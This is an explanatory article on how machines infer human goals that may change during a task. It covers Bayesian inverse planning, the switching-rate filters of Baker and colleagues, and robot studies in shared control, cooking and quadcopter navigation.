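# Predicting and Responding to People Whose Intentions Change During an Interaction

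## What it means for a person to change their mind during a task

Intention prediction means working out what a person is trying to achieve from what they have said and done so far. A robot helping a cook, a self-driving car among other drivers, and a software assistant halfway through a job all face this problem. It becomes harder when people change their minds before they finish.

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with a woman who is walking down a street, then pauses, turns, and runs back the other way. She may be acting erratically on the way to the same place, she may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have finished an errand nobody noticed and be heading to the next thing. In the earlier *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe), she may have been going the wrong way, remembered something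 she left behind, or spotted someone she wants to avoid. Her tastes may also have changed. These seven explanations are worth distinguishing because they lead to different predictions about what she will do next.

- She slipped. If the turn was the slip, she will soon turn round again and carry on. If the slip came earlier and she had been walking the wrong way, she will keep going back, toward the place she meant to reach from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) has a similar case, a walker who intends to take the shortest way home and has taken a wrong turn. The intention survives the mistake.
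- She ran an errand on the way to somewhere else, and the letter is now in the mailbox. She will go straight to her final destination. On another day, with another letter, she would make for the same mailbox from a different starting point.
- She already has what she came for. Her old goal has lapsed and gives little clue to the next one, much as finding food stops being a goal once a person has eaten (the example comes from *Causality in the human niche* (2025)).
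- She learned something and still wants to end up in the same place. The road ahead is shut, or her keys are at home. Expect a detour, or a second trip down the same pavement with the keys.
- She switched goals. She will head somewhere new, and won't resume the old trip even if nothing stands in her way.
- Her preferences changed. Today she looks like someone who switched goals, but next week, when the same choice comes up, she will choose differently from the outset.
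- Somebody else caused the change. If she is dodging an acquaintance, her next move depends on his, and once he has gone she may pick up where she left off.

That last explanation overlaps with the others because it gives a cause but not what the cause changed. Avoiding an acquaintance changes her route, for example, while a phone call from a friend could change her goal. When a machine's behaviour is the cause, the effect is called influence, but that term is too vague to be much use unless we also say whether the machine changed the person's actions, goals or preferences.

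An observer can't see any of this at the moment she turns. The observer has to rely on assumptions about what people usually want and how they usually pursue it, then wait for her to take more steps.

Even with more steps, it is harder to tell new information from a goal switch than the list suggests. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) showed people an animation of a hungry student looking for lunch. He walks past a Korean food truck, rounds a building, sees a Lebanese truck parked on the far side, and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers judged that he liked Mexican food best, Korean next and Lebanese least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck around the corner. His food preferences stayed the same throughout, but whether his goal changed depends on how it is described. He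 kept his goal if it was to get lunch, but dropped it at the corner if it was to get lunch from the Mexican truck. Both descriptions seem fair, and in practice a machine's designer decides between them by choosing which goals the machine can infer.

### Goal, intention and preference

A cook can change their mind about what to make after they have started. In *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025), for example, a robot cooked with a person who set out to make a berry smoothie and partway through switched to a fruit parfait.

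Her goal is the outcome she is currently acting to bring about, which is first a finished smoothie and later a finished parfait. The goal switch is the moment she abandons the smoothie for the parfait. Her intention is a goal she has settled on and her plan for reaching it, so it includes using the berries, yogurt and blender. Her preference is how she ranks outcomes, whether or not she acts on that ranking. For example, she might prefer a parfait to a smoothie, and either one to porridge, even while she is eating porridge.

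A person's plan, intention and goal can each change without the others. If a blender jams and someone mashes the berries by hand instead, their plan has changed but their goal hasn't. *When does a human replan?* (Shaikh and Goodrich, 2018) describes a robot-navigation system built around this difference. The robot already knows its destination, and the user chooses how to balance speed, stealth and efficiency in getting there. If enemies move, the robot needs a new path to serve the same intention. If the user stops caring about stealth and wants speed, the intention has changed although the destination hasn't.

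Now suppose she preferred parfait all along but thought the oatmeal had run out, and then finds a packet at the back of the shelf. Her goal changes while her ranking of breakfasts stays the same. Her preference changes only if the ranking itself does. For example, she might taste the mixture and find that blended fruit no longer appeals to her, in which case she will start with the parfait tomorrow.

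The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes preference changes that come from new beliefs from changes in basic evaluations. A shopper who prefers fluoride toothpaste because it prevents cavities may drop that preference if they stop believing it does, while still caring about their teeth as much as ever. Some authors have held that all apparent preference changes come from new beliefs and that the underlying preferences stay stable. The entry lists evidence against this view, including people's own experience of their tastes changing with age. A system watching one breakfast can hardly settle that dispute, but it may not be able to avoid the moral question of whose wishes to serve when preferences do change.

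A person's intention differs from their strongest desire because they have committed to it. *Desire and Intention* (Malle and Knobe, 2001) proposes that observers tell intentions from desires by their content, their role in reasoning and the degree of commitment. In this account, a person weighs desires against each other and arrives at an intention, which is one step away from acting. *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) makes commitment precise by specifying when an agent may drop a goal. *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning* (Makowski, 2016) examines the philosopher Michael Bratman's norm that intentions for the future should resist change to an appropriate degree.

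People seem to stick with their plans in practice, as well as being told that they should. In the experiments in *Intention beyond Desire*, participants stuck with a plan despite setbacks and avoided paths that would tempt them to replan. So a cook who is making a smoothie and comes to prefer parfait may still finish the smoothie, and her actions won't show that her preference changed. An observer who treats every small deviation as a change of goal is also wrong about how people behave.

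A person can also seem to have changed their mind when they haven't. Suppose a cook asks a robot for help with "something with berries and yogurt", the robot guesses that she wants a smoothie, and she then says she is making a parfait. She wanted a parfait from the beginning, so only the robot's belief has changed, meaning the probabilities it assigns to her possible goals.

The distinction affects how the robot should interpret her earlier actions. If she is only now revealing that she wanted a parfait all along, those actions were already aimed at the parfait, and the robot should treat them as evidence about how she makes one. If she switched, they were aimed at the smoothie, and some may be useless for predicting what she does next. Fetching berries is consistent with both explanations. Turning on the blender is hard to explain if she always wanted a parfait, unless she did it by mistake.

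Some cases fall between changing one's mind and discovering what one wanted all along. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences distinguishes gaps in a person's ranking that reflection could fill in only one way from gaps it could fill in several ways. If the cook's gap is of the first kind, she can find the answer by reflecting. If it is of the second kind, she had no ranking of parfait against smoothie until something made her choose, so she neither wanted her choice all along nor changed her mind.

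### Choice with some noise in it

To compare these explanations, a machine needs to estimate how likely an action is, given a goal. Most systems in this field use the same few components.

A state describes the situation at one moment, such as where the woman is, where the walls are, and whether the blender is on. An action is something she can do in that state. A policy is a rule that says, for every state, which action to take or how likely each action is. One goal can have many policies, since a cook can fetch the yogurt before the berries or after. A reward function gives each action or outcome a number for how much someone wants it, with penalties counting as negative rewards. In the mazes that Baker and colleagues used in 2009, the penalty is 1 for a step along the grid, about 1.41 for a diagonal step (the distance covered), and 1 for standing still, and the penalties stop when the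 agent reaches its goal. They compare this to golf, where every shot adds 1 to the score and a good player tries to finish with the lowest total.

A perfectly rational walker would always take the cheapest route. Real ones dawdle and misstep. Noisy-rational choice is the assumption that people usually, but not always, take the action that serves their goal best, and the usual formula for it is the softmax:

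$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_g(s,a')}}$$

The left side is the probability that the person takes action *a* in state *s* if their goal is *g*. Q is the total reward the person can expect from taking that action and then continuing toward the goal. The number e is about 2.718. The denominator adds up the numerator's value for every available action, so that the probabilities sum to one. β (beta) sets how deterministic the person's choices are.

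In a simple example, the woman is three steps from a library, on a pavement where she can only step forward or back, and each step has a reward of −1. We assume that after her next step she walks straight there. Stepping forward takes three steps in all, so its Q is −3, and stepping back takes five, so its Q is −5. With β = 1, e⁻³ is about 0.050 and e⁻⁵ is about 0.007, which gives her an 88% chance of stepping forward and a 12% chance of stepping back. With β = 2, the chance of stepping back falls to about 2%. With β = 0, she is equally likely to step either way.

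So one backward step is weak evidence of anything, but "she slipped" becomes less plausible as the steps accumulate. At β = 1, the chance that someone heading for the library takes five backward steps in a row is about 1 in 40,000, while someone heading for a café behind her would do it more than half the time. The formula doesn't determine which of the other explanations is best.

### The fixed-goal assumption

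Many systems are built on the assumption that the person has one goal throughout, which rules out most of those explanations. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe made this assumption in their early model "for simplicity", and the 2017 food-truck model keeps desires constant within an episode. Ghose and colleagues find the same assumption in most of the earlier work on robots that infer their human partners' intentions.

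Assuming that a person's goal stays fixed makes inference and planning much simpler. The machine can start with a probability for each possible goal. After each action, it multiplies each goal's probability by the probability of that action under that goal, then rescales the results to sum to one. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) uses an update of this form, with all goals equally likely at first and no term for a change of goal. Each action adds evidence about the same goal, and once the belief has settled, the machine can plan as if it knew the goal. The assumption also keeps the number of possibilities small. The 30 recipes in Ghose and colleagues' kitchen give 30 possibilities if the goal is fixed, but 870 if the person switches once from one recipe to another, not counting the different moments at which the switch could happen.

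The assumption is probably harmless for a short walk through a maze, and the evidence that people stick to their plans supports it. It seems less safe for a cooking session of nearly thirty steps.

The more consistently a person pursued their old goal, the longer a machine that assumes goals are fixed will keep serving it after they change their mind. Suppose the woman on the pavement takes ten steps toward the library and then switches to the café behind her. At β = 1, each forward step was about 7.4 times more likely if she was going to the library than if she was going to the café, so by the time she turns, an observer who began undecided holds odds of several hundred million to one on the library. Each backward step divides those odds by 7.4, so she has to take ten steps back before the observer is undecided again. If she had taken twenty steps before turning, she would have to take twenty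 back.

Besides being slow to recognize a new goal, the machine can become unable to recognize it. If it gives an action zero probability under some goal, seeing that action drops the goal's probability to zero, and later multiplication can't raise it. A robot whose parfait recipes never use a blender would rule out parfait as soon as the cook switched the blender on, and would still rule it out while she layered the fruit.

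A robot can keep helping with a task after the person has switched to another. Ghose and colleagues imagine a mason laying bricks outdoors with a robot that mixes the mortar. Rain drives the crew inside to hang drywall, and the site is too noisy for anyone to tell the robot. The water it has already fetched can still be used to rinse tools, but any more mortar it mixes will be wasted.

Lowering β makes reversals less surprising under a fixed goal, but it doesn't help the observer recognise a change of mind any sooner. In the 2009 analysis by Baker and colleagues, a fixed-goal model can account for the woman in the street only by treating her as a very noisy walker. Low values of β fit most paths moderately well and no path closely. They also weaken the evidence in every step, including the steps of people who never change their minds. At β = 0.25, a step toward the library favours it over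 the café by only about 1.6 to one, and after ten such steps the odds on the library are about 150 to one instead of hundreds of millions. A backward step removes only as much evidence as a forward step added, so the woman still has to walk ten steps back before the observer is undecided.

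## Inferring a goal that can switch

If an observer considers before each step that the woman on the pavement may have just changed her mind, they can notice a change without seeing her take ten steps back. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007) showed how to include this possibility in Bayes' rule in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, and several robot systems have since used almost the same equations.

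### Planning in reverse

Someone who wants to reach the library plans a route and walks it. Inverse planning infers the goal from the walk. The observer works out how the walker would probably act under each possible goal, then favours the goals that make the observed steps likely. Baker and colleagues compare this with vision, where the brain has to recover a scene from an image that many scenes could have produced. Many goals can likewise produce the same few steps, so the observer also needs some idea of which goals are likely before the walk begins.

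Bayes' rule combines the two:

$$P(g \mid a_1,\dots,a_t) \propto P(g)\prod_{i=1}^{t} P(a_i \mid s_i, g)$$

P(g) is the prior, the probability of goal *g* before she acts. Each factor in the product is the noisy-rational probability of one of her actions, given the state she was in and the goal *g*. The sign ∝ means the results must still be rescaled to sum to one.

With the same *g* in every factor, this is the fixed-goal update, which ignores the order of her actions. Ten steps forward on the pavement followed by ten steps back leave the observer with the same belief as twenty steps of dithering, although the first pattern looks much more like a change of mind. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) still applies this formula to people steering a cursor toward one of several targets.

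### Adding a switching rate

To let the goal change, the observer needs a probability for each possible change. The 2007 model gets by with a single number, the switching rate γ (gamma). If there are *k* possible goals, the woman keeps her current one after an action with probability 1 − γ, and moves to each of the others with probability γ/(k − 1). The observer then revises its belief *b* in two stages:

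$$\bar{b}_t(g) = (1-\gamma)\,b_{t-1}(g) + \frac{\gamma}{k-1}\,\bigl(1-b_{t-1}(g)\bigr)$$

$$b_t(g) \propto P(a_t \mid s_t, g)\;\bar{b}_t(g)$$

The upper line spreads belief across the goals, because she may have switched since her previous action. A little of each goal's probability moves to the others. The lower line is Bayes' rule again, applied only to the latest action. Her earlier actions affect the result only through the old belief, so the observer doesn't have to store them.

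Suppose the woman is heading for either the library or the café, the switching rate is 0.05, and each step is four times as likely under the goal it leads toward. With only two possible steps, she walks the right way 80% of the time, which corresponds to a β of about 0.7 in the softmax formula. After a long run of steps toward the library, the observer's belief that she is going there levels off at about 0.983. Each new step toward the library quadruples the odds, but spreading belief across the goals to allow for a switch lowers them again. At 0.983 the two effects cancel, so further steps toward the library don't make the observer any surer.

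Then she takes one step toward the café. Spreading the probabilities lowers the library's from 0.983 to 0.935 and raises the café's to 0.065. Multiplying each by the probability of that step given the goal yields 0.935 × 0.2 = 0.187 for the library and 0.065 × 0.8 = 0.052 for the café. Rescaling these to sum to one gives the library a probability of 0.78. A second step toward the café lowers it to 0.43, a third to 0.16 and a fourth to 0.06.

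After twenty steps toward the library, an observer who assumes the goal is fixed would put the odds at about a trillion to one in favour of the library, and would need to see twenty-one steps back before favouring the café.

Spreading probability across the goals also lets the observer reconsider a goal it has wrongly ruled out. In the two-goal example, each goal has a probability of at least 0.05 before every action. If a robot had set the probability of parfait to zero when the cook switched on the blender, it would give parfait some probability again at the next step, and could raise that probability as she layered the fruit.

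Baker and colleagues (2009) call this effect "an adaptive forgetting factor". Old evidence fades because each round of spreading pulls the belief back toward even odds. How fast it fades depends on what she does next, unlike in a system that discards everything older than, say, ten steps. If she takes five sideways steps that fit both destinations equally well, the belief that she is heading to the library falls from 0.98 to 0.79. Two clear steps toward the café would lower it far more.

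At a switching rate of 0, the observer keeps all the evidence from earlier actions, and the filter reduces to the fixed-goal formula. At the other extreme, the spreading erases that evidence and only the last action counts. The rate at which this happens depends on how γ is defined. If γ is the chance of moving to a *different* goal, as in the 2007 equations, it happens at (k − 1)/k for k goals, which is 0.5 for two goals and about 0.67 for three. The 2009 paper puts the extreme at 1, which makes sense if γ is instead the chance that she picks again from the whole list, possibly choosing the same goal. The two definitions are easy to confuse, but they agree only at zero.

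Forgetting old evidence makes the switching observer more easily misled by stray steps. Suppose the woman drops a glove and steps back to pick it up. The fixed-goal observer's odds fall from a trillion to one to a quarter of a trillion to one, which doesn't change its conclusion. The switching observer's probability for the library falls from 0.98 to 0.78, and she must take three more steps toward the library for it to recover. Two stray steps in a row make the observer favour the café. Someone who never changes her goal, but walks the right way only 80% of the time, will take two or more wrong steps in a row about three times in every hundred steps, and each time the observer will wrongly conclude that she has probably switched.

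A rate of 0.01 makes these false alarms rarer. It takes three contrary steps in a row to bring the library's probability below one half, and our steadfast walker produces such a run less than once in a hundred steps. But the observer also needs that extra step to detect a real switch, and no choice of rate avoids this trade-off. If the walker does change her goal about once in twenty steps, 0.43 is the correct probability after two contrary steps. It is an overreaction only if she changes her goal less often than the observer assumes.

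### Tests against human judgment

People seem to make roughly the same trade-off when they watch someone move. Baker and colleagues ran two experiments in the 2009 paper, each with 16 people from MIT's subject pool. They showed viewers animations of a dot moving through a small maze with three marked destinations, A, B and C, and a wall that sometimes had a gap in it. They told viewers that the dots were intelligent aliens. In the online experiment, the animation paused partway, and viewers picked the alien's most likely goal and rated the others against it. In the retrospective experiment, viewers saw the whole path before judging which goal the alien "had in mind" at an earlier point.

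The researchers compared these ratings with four models. Three differ in what they allow a goal to be. The fourth, the last-move rule, is the extreme case that ignores all earlier moves.

| Model | What it assumes | Correlation, online | Correlation, in retrospect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | One destination throughout | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Switching goal | The destination can change after any move | 0.97 | 0.95 |
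| Subgoal | One destination, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Last-move rule | Only the latest move matters | 0.96 | 0.91 |

A correlation of 1 means that the model's probabilities and the viewers' ratings rose and fell exactly together. The switching model has one more adjustable number than the fixed-goal model or the last-move rule, so the researchers used cross-validation to guard against favoring a model merely for being more flexible.

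The retrospective task is hard for the fixed-goal and subgoal models because the inferred goal must be the same at every point along a path. If the alien ends up walking to B, these models imply that it was going to B all along. A switching observer can use the later moves without letting them overrule the earlier ones. It runs the filter forward from the start and backward from the end, then combines the results. In the pavement example, suppose a long walk toward the library is followed by a long walk toward the café. Looking back, the observer assigns the library a probability of 0.95 two steps before the turn, 0.80 on the last step before it, 0.20 on the first step after it, and 0.05 on the next.

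The last-move rule comes closer, at 0.96 against 0.97 online. On most paths the latest move points the same way as all the earlier ones, so the two models produce nearly the same results. They differ on a small set of trials in which the latest moves are ambiguous but the whole path isn't.

In these trials the wall has a gap, but the alien walks around the wall instead of going through. Once past the wall, it makes a move that fits A and B equally well. Viewers rated A nearly twice as likely as B, presumably because an alien going to B would have used the gap. The last-move rule ignores the detour, so it rates A and B about equally likely. The fixed-goal, subgoal and switching models all favor A, as viewers did.

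When the next move clearly headed for B, viewers changed their answer to B at once. The last-move rule and the switching model did the same, but the subgoal model shifted only slightly towards B, and the fixed-goal model still gave A a higher probability because of the detour. Only the switching model matched the viewers' answers both when the recent moves were unclear and when they contradicted the earlier ones.

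I wouldn't take a switching rate for a robot from these experiments, though.

The best-fitting rate was 0.25 in the online task and 0.65 in the retrospective one, where the instructions added that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go. In the 2007 version of the online task, rates from 0.10 to 0.67 all gave correlations between 0.96 and 0.98 at the best-fitting β, so the ratings barely constrain the rate. The correlations also measure agreement with the viewers' guesses, not accuracy about a real person's goal.

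Another experiment in the 2009 paper exposed a weakness of the switching model. After watching an alien make the same detour from several starting points, 23 people predicted its route from a new one. They expected it to make the detour again, as if it had to stop somewhere on the way to its goal. The subgoal model's correlation with their predictions was 0.96, and the switching model's was 0.54. The switching model treats each detour as a change of goal, so it predicts more changes of goal where people predict the same detour.

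### Robots that use the filter

In shared control, a person steers a robot and the robot assists, so it has to estimate where the person is steering it. Jain and Argall (2018), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, built the switching filter into an assistive robotic arm. The filter uses the 2007 spreading step with a switching rate of 0.1. Its evidence is how close the hand is to each object and how well the user's joystick command agrees with the command the robot would choose for that object.

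The robot's confidence is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely goals. When the gap is below 30 percentage points, the robot doesn't assist. As the gap widens, it takes a larger share of the control, up to 70%. With a fast-forgetting filter, any stray joystick movement can therefore weaken the robot's help.

Twelve able-bodied novices tried the arm on four tasks. Three involved reaching for objects, and the fourth involved pouring and putting away. In one extra trial per task, the novices changed goal partway through, and the experimenters recorded when. Jain and Argall compared their filter with two other methods. The "amnesic" method, which is closely related to the last-move rule, uses only the current distance to each object. The memory-based method, which is closely related to the fixed-goal model, scores the whole path against a single goal.

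The results resemble those from the mazes but are less certain. The memory-based method was right more of the time when the goal stayed the same, and the filter was right more of the time when it changed, but neither difference was statistically significant. On trials where the goal changed, the memory-based method gave high probabilities to the wrong object, and the filter did significantly better on a score that penalizes such confident mistakes. The filter's drawback was a delay before it began to help on these trials. The amnesic method was slow to settle on any object.

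Users finished faster and switched control modes less often with the filter than without it. Practice may explain some of that gain, because everyone did the tasks first unaided, then with a simpler filter that used only distance, and last with the full filter. The participants also changed goals at the experimenters' request, which may look tidier than a spontaneous change. A method by Ghose and colleagues later outperformed the filter in a cooking test.

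*Intention Inference in a Dynamic Multi-Goal Environment* (Ong, Quieta and Basura, 2020) models a hospital nurse who moves among competing tasks and has to respond to emergencies. Human players controlled the nurse in a simulation while the model kept a distribution over the nurse's possible intentions and used it to forecast the nurse's path. A robot sharing the corridor would need such a forecast. The published abstract reports excellent performance but gives no figures, so it is better evidence that the problem matters than that the model solves it.

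### When the premises fail

All of this assumes that the observer has a complete list of goals. Jain and Argall assume that the user and the robot both know the list. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) adds the user's gaze as evidence but still infers intent over a set of known goals. If the true goal is missing, the probabilities still sum to one, so the observer favours whichever listed goal looks most similar. If a woman is walking to a chemist just beyond the library, our observer will assign a probability of 0.98 to the library. Adding a switching rate doesn't help, because the observer still considers only the goals on the list.

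One could add a goal called "something else", under which every action is equally likely. This would detect a person who paces back and forth, but not the woman going to the chemist, whose steps fit a trip to the library perfectly until she walks past it. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) has the robot propose goals during the interaction, and holds that the robot should not interfere when none of them is the person's true goal. Its update accounts for cases where the robot has not proposed the right goal or is giving the wrong help for it. Elhadad and Mirsky (2025), in *General Dynamic Goal Recognition*, argue more broadly that methods designed for a predefined set of goals struggle when goals are numerous and keep changing.

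The switching rate is hard to know, partly because it has no meaning without a length of time. One switch in a cooking session of 29 steps is a rate of about 0.035 per step. For a filter that updates ten times a second, a rate of 0.1 per update would describe someone who changes her mind about once a second. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025) gives its version of the rate for a stated interval. But like the 2007 model, it assumes that a switch is equally likely to lead to any other goal, when a cook holding berries and yogurt is surely more likely to switch to a parfait than to a stew.

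Sometimes the assumed switching rate is also used to smooth out noise in the model's scores. In *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026), a model that reads images and text scores a list of possible instructions, and its scores can jump when the camera view changes. The filter gives the current instruction a 0.90 chance of persisting and each alternative a 0.025 chance of replacing it, which keeps those jumps from redirecting the robot. This is a sensible use of the filter, but a single rate then has to account for both the operator's changes of mind and the noise in the scores, and the best value for one may be wrong for the other.

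A constant rate also means that nothing in the person's history makes a switch more likely. Under a rate of 0.05, a cook who has just started is as likely to give up as one who has failed three times to get the blender working. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) tests this assumption with a simulation of frustration, in which an agent's chance of abandoning its goal rises by 15 percentage points, up to 90%, each time it meets a barrier. The paper's model replaces the constant rate with a small neural network that keeps a running summary of past events. The neural network model predicted the agent's behaviour best, although a constant-rate model came close. It had a larger advantage in inferring what the agent wanted after giving up.

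They also applied it to ten thirsty mice exploring a maze, where water was available at most once every 90 seconds. A mouse that has just drunk has a reason to do something else for a while, and a memoryless switching rate can't represent that. The new model again predicted held-out behaviour better than an earlier method with a short, fixed memory. But the new model needs the complete recording before it starts, so a robot couldn't use it unmodified during a task. A simpler fix for the nurse would be to raise the switching rate when an alarm sounds.

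The remaining premise is that people act roughly rationally and that the observer knows how rationally. Jain and Argall fitted β to data from a pilot experiment, and *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* fitted it to 1,968 cursor movements with known targets. A value fitted to one group can fail for another. Suppose a user with a tremor moves the right way only 60% of the time, while the filter assumes 80%. Runs of two or more wrong movements will occur nine or ten times in every hundred movements, instead of three, and the filter will treat each run as a probable change of goal. Jain and Argall's arm is meant for people with motor impairments, but none took part in the study. They planned to tune β to each user in later work.

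Yin, Lu and Mou (2025), in *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics*, estimate this number, which measures how closely the target sticks to the shortest path, together with the goal. For each possible goal, their filter keeps a distribution over the number and updates it after every movement. Users no longer have to guess the number, but they still have to supply the switching probabilities. Imprecise movement is also hard to distinguish from goal switching, since a zigzag path could come from a clumsy person with one goal or a precise person who keeps changing it. The hardware tests used a flying robot and a four-legged one, so they don't show how well the method would work on people.

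Even a perfectly rational person can look irrational to an observer who knows more than she does. The maze models assume that the alien knows the whole layout, so they treat walking around the wall as evidence against B. If the alien hasn't noticed the gap, the detour isn't evidence against B. When it then turns toward B, the switching model will infer a change of goal that never happened.

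## Noticing a switch and deciding what still counts

The switching filter gives older evidence less weight, but it can't keep one past action and discard another. When a cook gives up on a smoothie and makes a parfait instead, the berries she fetched are still useful, but the running blender isn't. A robot that could tell which past actions still count would have better evidence about her new recipe and know how much of it she had already done.

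Ghose and colleagues built a method that sorts past actions in this way. It looks for a set of actions that still make sense together and infers a switch when it can't find one.

### Sorting through past actions

The robot starts with two lists. The goal bank holds the 30 recipes the robot can help with, all pastas, stews, salads, oatmeals, smoothies or parfaits. The policy bank holds many, though not all, of the sequences of steps that would produce each recipe. The steps are coarse, such as getting an ingredient, pouring it into a dish or turning on an appliance. The cook and the robot take turns, starting with the cook.

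As she works, the robot keeps a few candidate sequences, each a selection of her past actions that could all belong to one recipe. When she does something new, the robot adds it to every candidate and checks them against the policy bank. A candidate passes if some stored way of making a single recipe includes all its actions, in any order. If at least one candidate passes, the robot carries on. If they all fail, it infers that she has switched.

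An action that fits a person's earlier goal doesn't show that she still has that goal. If she switches from making a smoothie to making a parfait and then fetches yogurt, the robot can't tell that she has switched, because both recipes use yogurt. It will notice only when she does something that doesn't belong in a smoothie.

Once the robot infers a switch, it has to decide which earlier actions to keep. Checking every subset would take too long, since 14 past actions have more than 16,000 subsets. So it ranks the actions by generality, meaning how often each appears across the policy bank, and removes the least general first. It keeps up to three long sets of common actions that each fit into one recipe with her latest action.

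Ghose and colleagues tried this on a physical robot with the smoothie and the parfait. Once the berries were out and the blender was on, the robot fetched yogurt and a glass. The cook then put the yogurt in the glass instead of the blender. No single recipe includes berries, a running blender and yogurt in a glass, so the robot inferred a switch. The ranking rule should discard the blender first, because only smoothies need it, while berries go into several dishes. The berries and the yogurt in a glass fit a parfait. The robot then fetched oatmeal and added fruit.

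This keeps one blender action from permanently ruling out parfait, because the robot stops treating that action as evidence about her current goal.

Generality seems to be a better guide to which progress still counts than to which evidence does, though. An action common to many recipes is likely to be useful in the next one too, but for the same reason it is weak evidence of which recipe that is.

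### Getting the cook to show her goal

The robot also tries to make her next action informative. Ghose and colleagues call an action *differentiating* if it helps with only a few of the goals she might still have. Switching on the blender is differentiating, but fetching a bowl usually isn't.

Suppose a smoothie, a parfait and a bowl of oatmeal are all still possible, and each action scores one point for every recipe it helps with. Fetching berries might score three, fetching yogurt two and switching on the blender one. The robot fetches the berries, which helps whatever the person is making. Because nobody may repeat an action or skip a turn, she soon has to choose among actions that reveal more about her recipe. If the robot had switched on the blender, it would have helped only with the smoothie and used up the action that could have shown whether she was making one.

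To choose an action, the robot looks three actions ahead, considering the five most likely actions at each step. It adds up the scores of its own actions but not the person's, because counting hers would favour futures in which she also does the common, uninformative jobs. After a switch, it repeats this for each candidate sequence and adds the totals. It takes the first action of the best plan, waits for her response and plans again. Planning each action takes 2 to 5 seconds on a powerful graphics card.

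This robot gets its information while doing useful work, whereas some other methods probe a person with actions that may not help. But it relies heavily on the rules of the game, and a real cook has other options, such as waiting or fetching more berries.

### How well it worked

Ghose and colleagues tested three kinds of simulated cook on all 870 ordered pairs of recipes and averaged the results over three trials. The first kind never changed her goal, the second switched at a random point and made no mistakes, and the third also switched but had a 10% chance of a mistake at every step. A run without mistakes took 28.7 steps on average, so if the cook takes half of them, the third kind makes one or two mistakes per run.

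The researchers measured four things:

- how many steps after a switch the robot took to guess the new recipe for the first time
- how far through the run it made its last wrong guess
- how many extra steps the pair needed to finish
- the percentage of steps at which its guess was right

The first measure is the least reliable, because a robot can hit on the right recipe by luck and then abandon it.

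Ghose and colleagues mainly compared the new method with Jain and Argall's switching filter. They also ran two methods that steer the person but assume a fixed goal, Critical Decision Points and Information Gain Maximization, mostly to show how much ignoring switches hurts performance. The new method did best with both kinds of cook who switched. With the cook who never switched, the new method and the filter both made their last wrong guess around the middle of the run.

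It's harder to tell which part of the method produced the gain, because the comparison tests two features together. The new method both selects past actions and steers the cook, while the filter only observes. A filter with the same steering might perform closer to the new method.

The robot's guesses also depend on a classifier that the researchers trained on 300,000 generated action sequences. It identifies the right recipe for 86.8% of the sequences held back for testing. It uses which actions have happened, but not their order.

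The physical trial was much smaller. The only participant was a researcher who had helped build the system, and who made the same opening moves and switched recipes at the same moment for each method. A guess counted as right if the true recipe was among the robot's top three. The new method detected the switch quickly, while the filter identified the smoothie but did not reliably identify the parfait until the final step. The trial can show that the system runs, but not how well it would work with people who had no part in building it.

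The cook also said each action aloud, and software matched her words to the robot's list of steps. Relying on speech is a little awkward for a method meant for places where people can't talk to the robot, such as a noisy building site. Ghose and colleagues suggest that a camera could recognise the actions instead, but that would introduce errors of its own.

The paper also lists other limits. The robot must know all the goals in advance, the steps must be discrete, and nobody can wait or repeat an action. The ban on repeats matters because a cook who spills her smoothie and starts again has to fetch the berries twice. The simulated cooks switched at most once per run to keep the trials comparable, but the method allows more switches.

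### Doubting the model

The plausibility test has no category for mistakes. If a cook making a salad picks up chocolate by accident, the robot may infer that she has switched to dessert and may start helping with it. It should recover when she returns to the lettuce, because it still has her full history and can disregard the chocolate.

In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) have the robot estimate how far to trust its own predictions. In the noisy-rational formula, β usually describes the person, but they treat it as a measure of how well the robot's model currently explains her behavior, whatever the reason. Someone who walks around a coffee spill is behaving sensibly, but she looks irrational to a robot that doesn't know about the spill.

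The robot keeps probabilities for about ten values of β and updates them with Bayes' rule after each movement. Between updates, it moves the probabilities back toward equal so that older evidence counts less. It averages its predictions over all the values. When the low values become more probable, the predicted positions spread out and the robot leaves her more room.

Suppose the robot considers only two values of β for the woman walking to the library, 1 and 0.1, and initially gives them equal probability. She steps toward the library 88% of the time at β = 1 and 55% of the time at β = 0.1. If we ignore the drift, four steps toward the library raise the probability of β = 1 to 87%. If she then turns round, that probability falls to 64% after one step back, 32% after two and 11% after three. Over those three steps, the robot's predicted probability that her next step will be toward the library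 falls from 84% to 59%.

A switching filter would by now favour the café. This robot has merely stopped being sure about the library.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people, then played back each recording while simulating a small quadcopter flying through the same space. The quadcopter rejected any path with more than a 1% estimated chance of collision. They compared the adaptive method with two fixed versions, one with very low confidence (β = 0.05) and one with very high confidence (β = 10).

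When people walked straight to a goal on the robot's list, all three versions did about equally well. When people had to avoid a spill the robot had no information about, the adaptive version almost always kept a safe distance, while both fixed versions flew closer. The adaptive version also reached its destination sooner. In the third setup, people visited two listed goals and then walked back to the start, which wasn't on the list. All three versions kept similar distances there, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster.

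The researchers also flew a real quadcopter around a walking person. The method assumes that people don't react to the robot. People in the recordings couldn't have reacted, because the quadcopter was added to the scenes afterwards.

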